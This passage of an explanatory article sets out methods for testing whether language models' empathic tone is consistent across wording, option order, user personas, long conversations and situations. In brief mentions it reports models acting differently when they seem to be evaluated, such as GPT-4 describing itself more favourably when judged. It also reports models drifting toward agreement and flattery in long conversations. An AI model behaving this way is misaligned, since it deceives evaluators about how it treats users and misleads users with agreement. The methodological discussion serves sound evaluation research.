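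With two options, an empathic and a descriptive response, the chance level is about 62%, so a median of 63% would be almost the same as flipping a coin. On a seven-point scale, the same median would be a sign of consistency. The measure also ignores which response was more common, so the split model scores 100%, as would a model that never chose the empathic response.

Because the repeated answers were so alike, Hosseini and colleagues based their main comparisons on averages for each model setup or condition, not on single answers.

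### Which option comes first

Now suppose that the order of the two options matters, and a model takes the empathic option in 90% of runs when it comes first and in 50% when it comes second. A researcher who used only one order would report either 90% or 50%. Counterbalancing, which means showing each pair in both orders equally often, gives the average, 70%.

The model also takes whichever option comes first 70% of the time. When the empathic option is first, it takes that one in 90% of runs, and when the descriptive option is first, it takes that one in 50%. If a is the empathic rate when that option comes first and b the rate when it comes second,

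empathic rate = (a + b)/2,
first-option rate = (a + 1 − b)/2.

In this example, the model's preference for empathy and its preference for the first option are equally strong. The odds of choosing the empathic response are 9 to 1 when it comes first and 1 to 1 when it comes second, as they would be if the preference for empathy tripled the odds and position either tripled them or cut them to a third. On that assumption, the model would choose empathy 75% of the time if position had no effect. The counterbalanced estimate of 70% is therefore slightly too close to 50%, but it is much more accurate than either uncorrected figure, 90% or 50%.

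Counterbalancing also makes 50% the right baseline. A model that answers "A" to everything has a choice rate of 100% if the empathic option is always A, and 50% if it is A half the time. Without counterbalancing, a model with no preference about empathy could have a choice rate of 70%. But a counterbalanced 50% doesn't mean the model chooses at random. It might take the first option every time, so the results should include a and b as well as their average.

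Invalid answers can leave one option order with more valid answers than the other. Suppose the model gives 100 valid answers with the empathic option first, 90 of them empathic, and 60 with it second, 30 of them empathic. Pooling them gives 120 out of 160, or 75%. Averaging the rates for the two orders, 90% and 50%, gives the correct 70%.

An apparent position effect can also be a preference for a letter. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model may favour the token "A" because it is common in English, or favour an option for its place in the list, and that moving the right answer between slots can't separate these explanations. To separate them, a researcher would have to list B above A in half the requests. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) similarly reversed the numbering of long lists and found that models still favoured early entries, so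 the order itself mattered. For the choice rate, swapping the two descriptions is enough, because it cancels both preferences.

### Position effects in recent models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four-option knowledge questions. For each slot, they ran the test with every correct answer in that slot, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. The table shows this gap in percentage points for four of the models, without extended reasoning.

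| Model | English, direct answer | English, "think step by step" | Chinese, "think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

The effect was strongest in the smallest model, whose gap grew to 56.9 points when the prompt included five solved examples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models, and Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as almost immune. Still, GPT-5.2 had a gap of nearly 21 points in Chinese, so a large model isn't necessarily safe in every language.

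These questions have correct answers, and position is unlikely to change the choice of a model that reliably answers them correctly. Suppose again that coming first triples the odds of an option and coming second cuts them to a third. A model that would otherwise choose an option 98% of the time then chooses it in 99% of runs when it comes first and 94% when it comes second, a gap of about five points. If the model would otherwise choose the option half the time, the rates are 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 points. The choice between an empathic and a descriptive response may well be close to even, so small gaps on knowledge questions don't justify testing only one order.

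The direction of the effect is hard to predict. *SCOPE* (2025) found that several older models, including those behind ChatGPT at the time, most often picked the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites a study in which 43 models favoured the label "A" even after the researchers randomised the order. It concludes that telling a model about the shuffling, or asking it to reason step by step, doesn't eliminate the bias, which is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning reduces it. *GYROval* considers changing the order of the options the only workable remedy for services that return only text.

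### Repeated answers at temperature zero

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove variation between runs, unless that setting is itself the subject of the study. In one of his examples, the true rates are spread evenly between one third and 1, with an average of 67%. At a temperature of zero, every scenario with a rate above 50% becomes 100% and every other one becomes 0%, so the average rises to 75%. The setting also shifts the variation from runs to scenarios, so repeating the runs no longer averages it out.

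Rounding can still make the answers differ from run to run, because the last digits of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Providers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Batch size changes with server load, and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab names this changing load as the main reason services give different answers to identical requests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

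Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close two tokens' scores must be for this to matter. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The most likely next token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, while nothing changed when they ran the model alone twice. In all 62 steps, the scores of the top two tokens had been less than 0.05 apart. By the temperature formula given earlier, a gap that small splits the probability between those two tokens at most 51 to 49 at a temperature of 1.

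The result depends on the number format. In another comparison, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 45 changes with the same 16-bit format, 320 with bfloat16, a coarser format, and none with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, nearly all the disturbances to the gap were below 0.375, and a gap of that size corresponds to a split of 59 to 41. Rounding should therefore rarely change a one-letter answer unless the model is nearly undecided in that scenario.

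When a model reasons before answering, there are many more places where two tokens can nearly tie, and one early change can lead to a different argument. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt sent to Qwen3-8B in five batch arrangements. Four produced the same text and one diverged at the 58th token, though a single example doesn't show how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect on scores at temperature zero by changing the type and number of processors and the batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition maths had a standard deviation of up to 9%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that short answers and probabilities near 0 or 1 are the least affected.

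Counts of repeated answers support this, although they come from older models. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models the same questions ten times at a temperature of zero. On a two-option task asking whether a path leads back to its starting point, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times for 99.6% of the questions, and the least stable model did so for 84.8%. GPT-4o's full replies were identical in only 46% of cases. On college maths, its final answers agreed all ten times for just half the questions. A model's choice can therefore be stable when its wording isn't, and a tone score for the written reply may vary more than the answer letter above it.

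Providers don't promise identical answers to the same prompt. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that Google describes its models' output as "mostly" deterministic and that Anthropic recommends sampling several times to check consistency. Users can't set GPT-5's temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out, so its choice rate can only be estimated from repeated runs at OpenAI's setting.

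## What it means for empathic tone to be consistent

Repeated runs show whether a model gives the same answer to the same prompt, but people who call a chatbot's empathy consistent usually mean more than that. They may mean that its tone doesn't depend on how someone words a message, who they are or how long they have been talking. Or they may mean that its tone reliably suits the message, so the tone has to change from message to message. A model can have one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test.

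| Property | What the tester changes | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stable across wordings | The phrasing or format of the question, but not its meaning | "Which reply would you give?" produces 80% empathic choices and "Choose A or B" produces 35% |
| Equal across people | Who the person in the scenario is | A 25-year-old whose dog died gets condolences, and a 60-year-old gets the facts |
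| Steady over time | How much conversation comes before the message | The model comforts the user in the second message and recites facts about a similar loss in the fiftieth |
| Responsive to the situation | What the message calls for | Someone who only wants a train time gets sympathy |

### The same choice in different words

A wording test needs several prompt variants with the same meaning. Suppose a researcher writes ten and runs each on 50 scenarios in both option orders, for 100 answers per variant. The obvious summary is the gap between the highest and lowest choice rates, but chance alone produces some gap. Every variant uses the same scenarios, so only the variation between runs counts. If the true rate is 70% under every wording and ρ is 0.3, each variant's rate has a standard deviation of

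√((1 − 0.3) × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.038.

The highest and lowest of ten such rates typically differ by about three standard deviations, or 12 points. A gap of 10 points is therefore no evidence that wording matters, while the 45-point gap in the table would be very strong evidence.

The overall rate can also stay the same while individual choices change. Under one wording, a model might choose empathy for the dog's owner but not for the tenant with the flooded flat, and under another it might do the reverse. The rate would be 50% under both wordings. The researcher should also count the scenarios in which the majority choice switches.

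Nobody appears to have published this test for a choice between empathic and descriptive responses, so the evidence comes from tests of other choices. Nahum and colleagues found that adding one sentence, such as a promise of $1,000, changed how often models chose a task by tens of percentage points, but such a promise changes the meaning as well as the wording. The answer format also matters, since Mahajan and colleagues found that many preferences disappeared once models could give a neutral answer.

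*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) studied altruistic choices with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. Ma varied the model's assigned persona and the framing of the game, and compared models within and across families. The models' choices depended on both the model and the prompt, with no clear pattern. If one kind of wording always made models more generous, a researcher could correct for it. Without such a pattern, each model needs its own set of prompt variants. However, giving away money differs from writing a kind reply, and the models Ma tested are now old.

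A persona is also a bigger change than a paraphrase. A model told to play a brusque mechanic should sound less sympathetic, so a lower choice rate would show only that it follows instructions. It would be more worrying if the rate changed because the persona had a different name or home town.

Some apparent paraphrases also add information. In *The Effect of Emotional Explicitness on Cognitive and Affective Empathy* (Uzun, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, two small models replied to 24 situations with and without a closing sentence such as "I felt really guilty." Naming the emotion raised the rated warmth of the replies by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The raters often disagreed, and part of the rise may come from models repeating the emotion word. But even a real rise wouldn't be inconsistent, because the closing sentence states an emotion that the model would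 otherwise have to infer.

### The same choice for different people

To test whether a model treats people alike, a researcher keeps the scenario and changes one fact that shouldn't matter, such as the age of the dog's owner. The researcher then analyzes the differences within scenarios, as when comparing the two versions of the protocol. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove equal treatment. With 50 scenarios and a standard deviation of 0.3 among their differences, the 95% interval extends about 8 points in each direction, so the real gap could be that large even if the observed difference is zero. It is better to decide in advance how large a gap would matter and to use enough scenarios to rule it out. Ruling out a gap of more than five points would take about 140 scenarios if the observed difference is zero, and somewhat more if it isn't.

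The broadest test so far used written replies instead of choices. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) took 300 people's accounts of emotional experiences and attached descriptions of the person's age, gender and culture. They combined eight cultures, four genders and six age groups, with the option of omitting each attribute, to make 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 personas. Four models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o Mini, replied to the same experiences attributed to different personas. Software scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three aspects of empathy: emotional reaction, interpretation of the person's experience, and exploration of feelings the person hadn't mentioned.

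The personas changed the scores, but the size of the change depended on how much else the description included about the user. When it gave only the user's age, as 55 or over, Llama's exploration score fell by 0.67, a third of the scale. When it could also include gender and culture, being 55 or over lowered the score by just 0.003. A researcher who tested age alone would therefore have reported a large bias against older users that almost disappears with fuller descriptions.

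One possible reason is that adding any description changes how a model writes. GPT-4o Mini's replies were less empathic for nearly every persona than for a user with no description, and prejudice against particular groups can't explain that. Comparing a 60-year-old with a 25-year-old is therefore safer than comparing a 60-year-old with someone of unknown age. Testing many groups also creates false alarms. With 315 personas and the usual 5% threshold, about 16 would appear to differ from the baseline even if none did.

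All four models expressed the least empathy towards users from what the study calls the Confucian culture. This difference could reflect a stereotype about emotional restraint, but the models were also told to tailor their replies to the persona, so they may have been adapting to the user. Whether a difference is unfair depends on whether the user's attribute should affect the reply. A nine-year-old whose dog has died may need different words from an adult, but both should get some sympathy.

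UC Santa Cruz reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, empathised more when told that it was responding to a woman. *Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2024), the paper behind this claim, used a different design. The researchers asked 126 undergraduates to describe the three best and three worst events of their lives, which produced 756 stories. About 2,586 online workers each read one story and rated how much empathy they felt for the storyteller, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o answered the same question about the same stories. Its average rating was 3.6, compared with 3.2 for the human readers.

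In some versions of the prompt, GPT-4o received a persona based on one of those readers. The gender in the published prompt is that of the persona, not the storyteller, so the experiment can't show whether the model treats women who tell it their troubles differently from men. The personas also had little effect, raising the average rating by 0.02 to 0.09 points.

The same account describes GPT-4o as too empathic about sad events and unmoved by happy ones. The paper's figures support the first claim but not the second. GPT-4o rated its own empathy higher than people rated theirs, by 0.46 standard deviations for negative stories and 0.22 for positive ones. The second claim seems to come from a separate analysis of the reasons given for each rating. People who cited the pleasantness of the event tended to report more empathy, but citing it made no difference to GPT-4o's ratings.

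Two features of the study limit what this result shows about tone. First, the published prompt includes a worked example, a story about losing a job with an empathy rating of 4, which may have raised the model's ratings of other sad stories. Second, GPT-4o rated its own empathy, and a model that reports a 4 for someone's wedding could still write dull congratulations. The researchers suggest that future work examine the words models use.

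### The same tone late in a long conversation

Inzlicht and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's expressions of empathy did not decline over time. The University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* describes four experiments in which people judged written replies to a series of scenarios. They rated ChatGPT's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. The study's lead author, Dariya Ovsyannikova, said that "AI doesn't get tired." However, these ratings compare individual replies and don't test whether the hundredth reply in a conversation would be as good as the first.

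A steady choice rate over 800 separate runs doesn't test this either, because each run starts from the beginning. The trials must run in one conversation, with all the earlier messages and answers left in.

A model probably doesn't tire the way a caregiver does, because its parameters normally stay the same throughout a conversation and it has no strain to recover from. But the text it is continuing gets longer with every message, and that can change its tone.

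A direct test would put 40 choices into one conversation and repeat this in, say, 30 conversations, with the scenarios in a new random order each time. The researcher can then estimate the trend from

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × trial number,

where p is the probability of an empathic choice. In the experiments by Cameron and colleagues, people's odds of choosing empathy fell by about 2% with each trial, which corresponds to a b of about −0.02. A model that began at 75% and declined at that pace would be at about 58% on the fortieth trial. The analysis should treat each conversation as one unit.

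To find the cause of a decline, the researcher could run conversations of the same length in which the first 39 trials are about bakery opening hours and only the last is emotional. If the model also chooses empathy less often in that last trial, the cause is the length of the conversation rather than repeated exposure to other people's troubles.

A flat rate of empathic choices is also ambiguous, because a model that can see its own 20 earlier empathic choices may be continuing the pattern. To test for this, the researcher can write descriptive choices into the history and check whether the model's next choice follows them.

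*From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) used a similar method on written replies. The researchers filled the earlier turns of a conversation with replies that followed an empathic pattern suited to the task, then measured how far the next reply departed from it. This history alone did not keep the tone steady in two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 Mini. They departed most from the pattern when they had no extra training or instructions, especially in longer conversations. Versions with added components trained for each kind of task stayed closer to it.

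*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found more rebuttal, hedging and negativity in early turns and more agreement and positivity in late ones. Growing agreeableness may therefore be as much of a risk in long conversations as growing coldness. A judge that scored only warmth could mistake this agreeableness for sustained empathy.

Warmth and agreement can also change separately. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between people and language models in two experiments with 82 participants in total. Over several turns, the models' usual replies came across as hollow because they offered the same generic validation whatever the person had disclosed. When a prompt made the model criticise its own drafts, the tone became more natural, but the replies also agreed with the user more. A test of long conversations should therefore score agreement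 separately from tone.

Some repetition is invisible to a tone score. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, extended the earlier work on templated replies to whole conversations. They measured "stickiness", the probability that an empathic tactic used in one turn appears again in the next:

P(tactic in this turn | tactic in the previous turn).

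The study compared 322 emotional-support conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 50 conversations in which a human gave the support. Stickiness was between 0.50 and 0.56 for the models and 0.27 for people. Similarity in meaning, measured automatically, was almost the same for both groups, so the models were repeating the same kind of move, often by giving more advice, rather than just repeating sentences.

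These figures partly reflect how common each tactic is. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns, and a tactic that appears at random in 80% of turns will follow itself 80% of the time. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculated how often a tactic appears when the previous turn did not contain it. The previous turn made a large difference for models but little for people, so frequency doesn't fully explain the figures. The models are several generations old, and there is no comparable figure for current ones.

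The repetition seems to matter to users, since those whose conversations had higher stickiness were less willing to return (a correlation of −0.29). Training can reduce it. When Zhan and colleagues trained a small model with rewards for both empathy and a change of tactics, its stickiness was about a quarter lower and its empathy scores were higher than those of the same model without this training. A good supporter may first acknowledge the loss of the dog, later ask about it, and only then suggest what to do about work. The tone stays warm while the content changes, so a study of long conversations should report the tone score and the repetition of tactics separately.

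An average over many turns can also hide a single bad one. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers rated each reply across their 695 conversations with language models. They rated conversations with even one poor turn much lower overall. If a model had a 2% chance of a cold reply on every turn, independently of the others, its average would look excellent, yet about 55% of its 40-turn conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). The share of conversations with a bad turn is therefore worth reporting beside the average.

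### A tone that fits the situation

A model that responds empathically to every message would pass all the tests so far, even though it doesn't adapt its tone to what the message is about. It would respond with empathy to a bereavement in any wording, from anyone and at any point in the conversation, but it would also do so when someone asks when the last train leaves.

People vary how much empathy they express, and Wang and Juan (2026) offer a baseline in *Expecting Empathy*. They collected 28,239 posts from three Reddit advice communities, each with its top-ranked reply, and sorted the posts with software that looked for phrases about decisions and emotions. A task-focused post might ask whether to negotiate salary before or after signing, while an emotional disclosure might say that the writer feels lost after being laid off. Wang and Juan call a combination of the two "decision support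 under stress", such as a post from someone terrified of choosing wrongly between two job offers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each reply's empathy from 0 (none) to 3 (sustained over several sentences).

| | Task-focused | Decision under stress | Emotional disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average empathy, all replies | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Replies with no empathy | 78% | 61% | 61% |
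| Share of the reply that gives practical help | 88% | 83% | 77% |
| Average empathy, career advice | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Average empathy, business | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Average empathy, personal finance | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

People replying to someone with a stressful decision expressed about as much empathy as those replying to a purely emotional post, and about twice as much as those answering a task-focused one. They did so without giving up much practical help. For someone whose dog has died and who has an hour before work, the human pattern would be to acknowledge the situation briefly and then give advice.

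The average doubled from 0.24 to 0.47 partly because the two kinds of post came from different mixes of communities. More than half of the task-focused posts were from the business community, while more than half of the stressful decisions were from the career community, where replies of every kind were warmer. If the stressful decisions had the same mix of communities as the task-focused posts, their average would be about 0.39. The two kinds of post still differ within each community, but about a third of the pooled gap comes from the mix of communities.

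The community mattered as much as the type of post. Task-focused questions about careers received more empathy on average than emotional disclosures about money. A single standard for the level of empathy in replies would therefore be wrong for at least some of these settings.

The scores are uncertain because Wang and Juan did not check them against human raters. A separate method based on key phrases agreed only weakly with the language model on individual replies but ranked the types of post in the same order. The top-ranked reply is the one voters liked, and among replies to stressful decisions, those with the most votes showed less empathy than the rest. The baseline describes what is normal and popular on an anonymous forum, and Wang and Juan warn against adopting it as a target for AI. They also say that current models are uniformly empathic, but they did not test any model's replies.

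To find out whether a model is responsive, a researcher needs scenarios of each type and a separate choice rate for each. Here are three hypothetical models, with equal numbers of scenarios per type:

| Model | Task-focused | Decision under stress | Emotional disclosure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 10% | 70% | 95% | 58% |
| Indifferent to the situation | 58% | 59% | 58% | 58% |
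| Always empathic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The overall rate can't distinguish the responsive model from the indifferent one, and it would put the model that always chooses empathy at the top of a ranking. Each of the separate rates should have its own interval. For the difference between two types, the standard error is

√(s₁²/k₁ + s₂²/k₂),

where s is the standard deviation of the scenario rates within a type and k is the number of scenarios. With 20 scenarios per type and standard deviations of 0.3, the 95% margin is about 19 points. That is precise enough to detect the responsive model's 85-point difference between task-focused posts and emotional disclosure, but it would leave a 15-point difference in doubt.

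Scenarios of different types also differ in subject and length. Pairs that add distress to the same request remove most of this problem:

> The timetable shows trains to Leeds at 21:40 and 22:14. Which is the last one?

> An ambulance has just taken my father to hospital in Leeds. The timetable shows trains to Leeds at 21:40 and 22:14. Which is the last one?

The descriptive task in the earlier protocol asked for a reply that "describes this person's circumstances", which would be useless to someone who wants to catch a train. It should instead ask for the facts this person needs. A responsive model would choose the empathic task more often for the second message than for the first.

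Even then, the best reply to the second message is probably something like "I'm so sorry about your father. The last train is at 22:14." A forced choice rules out this reply, although it is close to what people did in the Reddit replies. The researcher should therefore also let the model answer freely and compare the tone scores for the two messages. Unlike a choice rate, these scores can be compared with the human baseline if the judge uses the same scale and instructions. Both the level of the scores and the difference between them matter, because a model that scored 2.0 on task-focused posts and 2.2 on stressful decisions would adjust its tone by roughly as much as people do while expressing far more empathy throughout.

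Someone also has to decide which situations call for empathy, and users don't always agree. Suh and colleagues found that users' judgments of empathy were highly individual and often depended on expectations they never stated in the conversation. A language model that tried to predict users' ratings on a five-level scale was right 49% of the time. Before running the test, researchers should have several people independently sort the scenarios by how much empathy they call for, then report results separately for the scenarios on which those people disagree.

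## What a choice rate says about a model's dispositions

Suppose a model takes the empathic option in 78% of its choices, with a narrow interval around that figure. It is tempting to say that the model is inclined towards empathy. That claim rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The model takes the empathic option more often than a suitable baseline.
2. The wording, order and length of the options don't explain this, and neither does a guess at the answer the researcher wants.
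3. The model's choices predict how it writes when nobody offers it a choice.
4. The model still chooses empathy when that means giving something up.

The conclusion is that the model has a disposition towards empathic tone. A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way under stated conditions, whatever its cause. It doesn't require a desire; sugar, for example, has a disposition to dissolve in water. The choice rate is relevant only to the first premise, so the other three need separate tests.

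### Tendency, preference and feeling

"Disposition" can refer to stronger or weaker claims. The weakest is that the model has a behavioural tendency, meaning it usually responds with an empathic tone in situations like those tested. This claim depends on the first three premises. Without evidence about the model's free writing, the researcher has shown only that it tends to pick certain options in a test.

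The claim that a model prefers empathy is stronger. It means that the model gives empathy some weight against other aims, such as brevity or following instructions. This claim also needs the fourth premise, because a model might choose empathy only when it doesn't conflict with another aim.

The strongest claim is that the model is concerned about the person or feels something. None of the premises supports it, and a higher choice rate wouldn't help. Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis according to

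new odds = old odds × P(choices | feeling) / P(choices | no feeling).

A model that learned from human writing, and whose developers then rewarded kind replies, would probably choose empathy whether or not it felt anything. Because that choice is about equally likely in either case, a rate of 78% or even 100% leaves the odds that the model has feelings roughly unchanged. It also doesn't show that the model lacks them.

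Biologists treat trade-offs as some evidence of pain in animals. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks, for example, abandon a poor shell more readily than a good one. Trade-offs are weaker evidence of pain in a language model because, unlike a crab, it has learned from millions of descriptions of how people in pain behave and could reproduce the pattern without being in pain.

### Choosing a baseline

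The obvious baseline for two options in counterbalanced order is 50%, but this assumes that the options are equally attractive apart from their empathy, which they rarely are. A model may choose the empathic reply at a high rate only because the descriptive reply was bad, rather than because it has a strong preference for empathy.

The human average of about 35% is no better, because a model at 45% would exceed it and still choose description more than half the time.

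Given these objections, a choice rate can't show that a model is empathic in general, but it can still support a claim about stated conditions. A researcher can state in the claim which alternative the model was offered, and can test several kinds of descriptive option. The control pair about the bakery is the most useful baseline because it comes from the same model in the same format.

### A guess at the wanted answer

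Counterbalancing, matched lengths and several prompt variants control for order, length and wording, but they don't help if the model infers what the researcher hopes to see. A prompt that presents a grieving user and a choice between feelings and facts strongly hints at this. The empathy selection task has also been in print since 2019, so models' training data may well include descriptions of it.

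Models seem to recognise some published experiments. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave open-weight models a version of the dictator game in which player A offers player B a share of a pot. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish A offers nothing. Most of the models tended to offer about half. When asked to explain its offer of 40%, Microsoft's Phi 4 cited game theory findings about which offers people commonly accept.

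But A needs B's acceptance only in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the game Phi 4 was playing, A gains from a refusal. The model had apparently recalled the results of a similar experiment instead of working out the payoffs in this one. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing but made the same mistake, on the assumption that B would "accept something rather than nothing".

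Cook and colleagues then disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full price. The trader's payoffs are the same as player A's, but the models' offers moved towards zero. The researchers judged from the models' written reasoning that the disguise worked at least partly by steering the models away from the academic literature.

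The result may also reflect the difference between giving a discount to a financial institution and giving a gift to a person. A model with a stable inclination to share could offer half in one case and nothing in the other. Disguising an empathy test would raise the same problem. There seems to be no published evidence on whether models recognise the empathy selection task, and economic games are only a rough guide to whether they do.

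A researcher can measure how much a model's guess about the expected answer affects its choices without disguising the test. Half of the prompts state that the researchers expect models to choose empathy, and the other half state that they expect description. If the model chooses empathy 81% of the time with the first statement and 74% with the second, guessing can't explain much. If the rates are 95% and 38%, it could explain nearly everything. This method probably overstates the effect, since an ordinary prompt only hints at what the researchers expect. Reading the model's reasoning is less reliable. A remark that "this looks like a test" is informative, but its absence isn't, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

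Even if guessing explains the choices, a model that always guesses that people in distress want sympathy, and then supplies it, has a tendency towards empathic tone. The objection succeeds only if the guess depends on being in a test. A model that chose kind responses for researchers but wrote curtly to users would have no tendency worth reporting. There is some reason to worry about this, because Cook and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when it seemed to realise that someone might judge its answers.

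### From choosing to writing

A researcher can test whether a model's choices predict its writing by giving it the same scenarios without any options and scoring the tone of its replies. Suppose the model chose the empathetic option for the dog's owner in nine runs out of ten, and for the tenant with the flooded flat in three out of ten. If choices predict writing, its replies to the owner should be warmer than its replies to the tenant.

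The correlation across scenarios will fall short of 1 even if the link is perfect, because both measurements are noisy. The highest value to expect is

√(reliability of the choice rates × reliability of the tone scores),

where reliability is the share of the variation between scenarios that reflects real differences. For choice rates based on m runs, it is mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), which is 0.81 with ten runs and a ρ of 0.3. If the tone scores have a reliability of 0.6, a perfect link would appear as a correlation of about 0.70. An observed correlation of 0.5 would therefore be good evidence for the third premise.

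*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that a model's description of itself predicts its behaviour. Twelve instruction-trained models filled in personality questionnaires and then took behavioural tests, such as how many cards they would turn over in a gambling game and whether they would change an answer when the user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction known from people, which is close to chance. Telling the models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

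Questionnaire answers may still be related to behaviour, but in ways that don't resemble the human pattern. If the two were unrelated, about 5% of the links should have been significant at the usual threshold, not 24%. Larger models also did somewhat better. The links matched the human direction in 68% of cases for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, though only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. All of these models are now old, and none was a reasoning model.

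A forced choice is also closer to behaviour than a questionnaire is, since picking a reply resembles sending one, but how close depends on the design. A model asked "Which kind of reply would you give?" has to predict its own behaviour, and Han and colleagues found such predictions unreliable. A choice between tasks is closer to behaviour if the model then carries out the one it picked.

Questionnaires about empathy itself are harder still to interpret. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, GPT-4o scored 14 on the TEQ, compared with about 44.5 for psychology undergraduates, and five models scored exactly 0. The TEQ has 16 items scored from 0 to 4, and half of them are worded so that agreement means low empathy. Those items are usually reverse-scored, so answering "never" throughout gives 32. A score of 0 therefore seems more likely to come from counting refusals as zeros, or from not reversing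 those items, than from answers that express very low empathy. The paper's main text doesn't explain how the researchers scored refusals.

GPT-4o's two self-reports of empathy also conflict. Its score on the TEQ was far lower than people's, but in the study by Roshanaei and colleagues, its ratings of its empathy for particular storytellers were higher than people's. At most one of these self-reports can be a good guide to how it writes.

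The same paper's tests of cognitive empathy have correct answers, so they avoid the problem of self-report. On a test of which emotion a situation would cause, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and psychology students scored 0.71. This is evidence that GPT-4o can identify what people would feel, but a model with that ability may still reply without empathy.

### What a model could give up

In the human task, empathy usually felt like more work than description, so people who chose it gave up an easier option. A test for models needs a comparable drawback to choosing empathy. A fair rule is to count something as a drawback for a model only if the model avoids it when the options are otherwise equal.

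By this rule, a longer task may not be a drawback for the model. A researcher can test this by offering two factual tasks that differ only in length. If the model picks the 100-word task as often as the 30-word one, then the extra length of an empathic reply is not a drawback either.

Another candidate is a lower score. The prompt might announce that the empathic task loses points, with a penalty that varies between runs. A simple model of the choice is

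log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × penalty,

where p is the probability of choosing empathy. The model is indifferent when the penalty equals a/b. Here are three hypothetical models that all choose empathy 90% of the time when it is free:

| Penalty | Weighs the penalty | Ignores the penalty | Gives way at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 points | 75% | 90% | 8% |
| 10 points | 50% | 90% | 3% |

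The model in the "weighs" column has the clearest preference for empathy, worth about ten points. The model that ignores the penalty may have an even stronger preference, or points may simply not affect its choices. Putting a penalty on one of two bakery tasks would show which explanation is right. If the model ignores the penalty there too, points don't affect its choices.

The dictator game has the same ambiguity. The share that models offered barely depended on the size of the pot. This may be a sign of consistent preferences, as Cook and colleagues suggest, but nobody paid the models, and one that treated the money as fictional could produce the same result. However, Nahum and colleagues found that models don't always ignore promised money.

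Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, defines empathy as the willingness to leave a requested goal to meet someone's need. In one scenario, a model that is supposed to collect coins sees someone being harassed. Without steering, three small models showed high empathy in a scenario about suicide and varying empathy in the others. This pattern could arise because greater need outweighed the assigned goal, or because developers trained the models to respond carefully to any mention of suicide.

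A conflicting instruction is probably the best substitute for effort, because models are trained to follow instructions and generally do. A researcher could tell the model to keep to the facts and count how often it offers condolences anyway. Some of those condolences may simply be failures to follow the instruction, so the test needs a control. If the model also adds chatty remarks to replies about the bakery under the same instruction, its condolences don't show that it values empathy.

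A tight word limit avoids even that problem, because the model can express empathy without breaking any rule. If someone whose father is in hospital asks about the last train and the reply is limited to 12 words, "I'm so sorry about your father" uses six and leaves six for the answer. The researcher can then gradually lower the limit and record the point at which the model drops the condolence.

The analogy with human effort holds only in part. These tests can support a claim about preference, because they can show which of two competing aims the model acts on. They can't show that giving something up is unpleasant for the model. Even in people, reported effort predicted choices only weakly.

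### The character and the tendency

A language model can write as a nurse, a loan officer or a pirate, depending on what its prompt suggests. On one view, a choice rate measures only which character the prompt suggests. A model would comfort a grieving user because the user's message suggests a character who comforts people.

Some dictator game results fit this view well. The table shows the share of the pot that six models offered when the prompt didn't ask for reasons, estimated from the regressions in *What Do LLMs Want?*

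| Model | Advising player A | Asked to take the role of player A | Addressed directly as a player |
|---|---|---|---|
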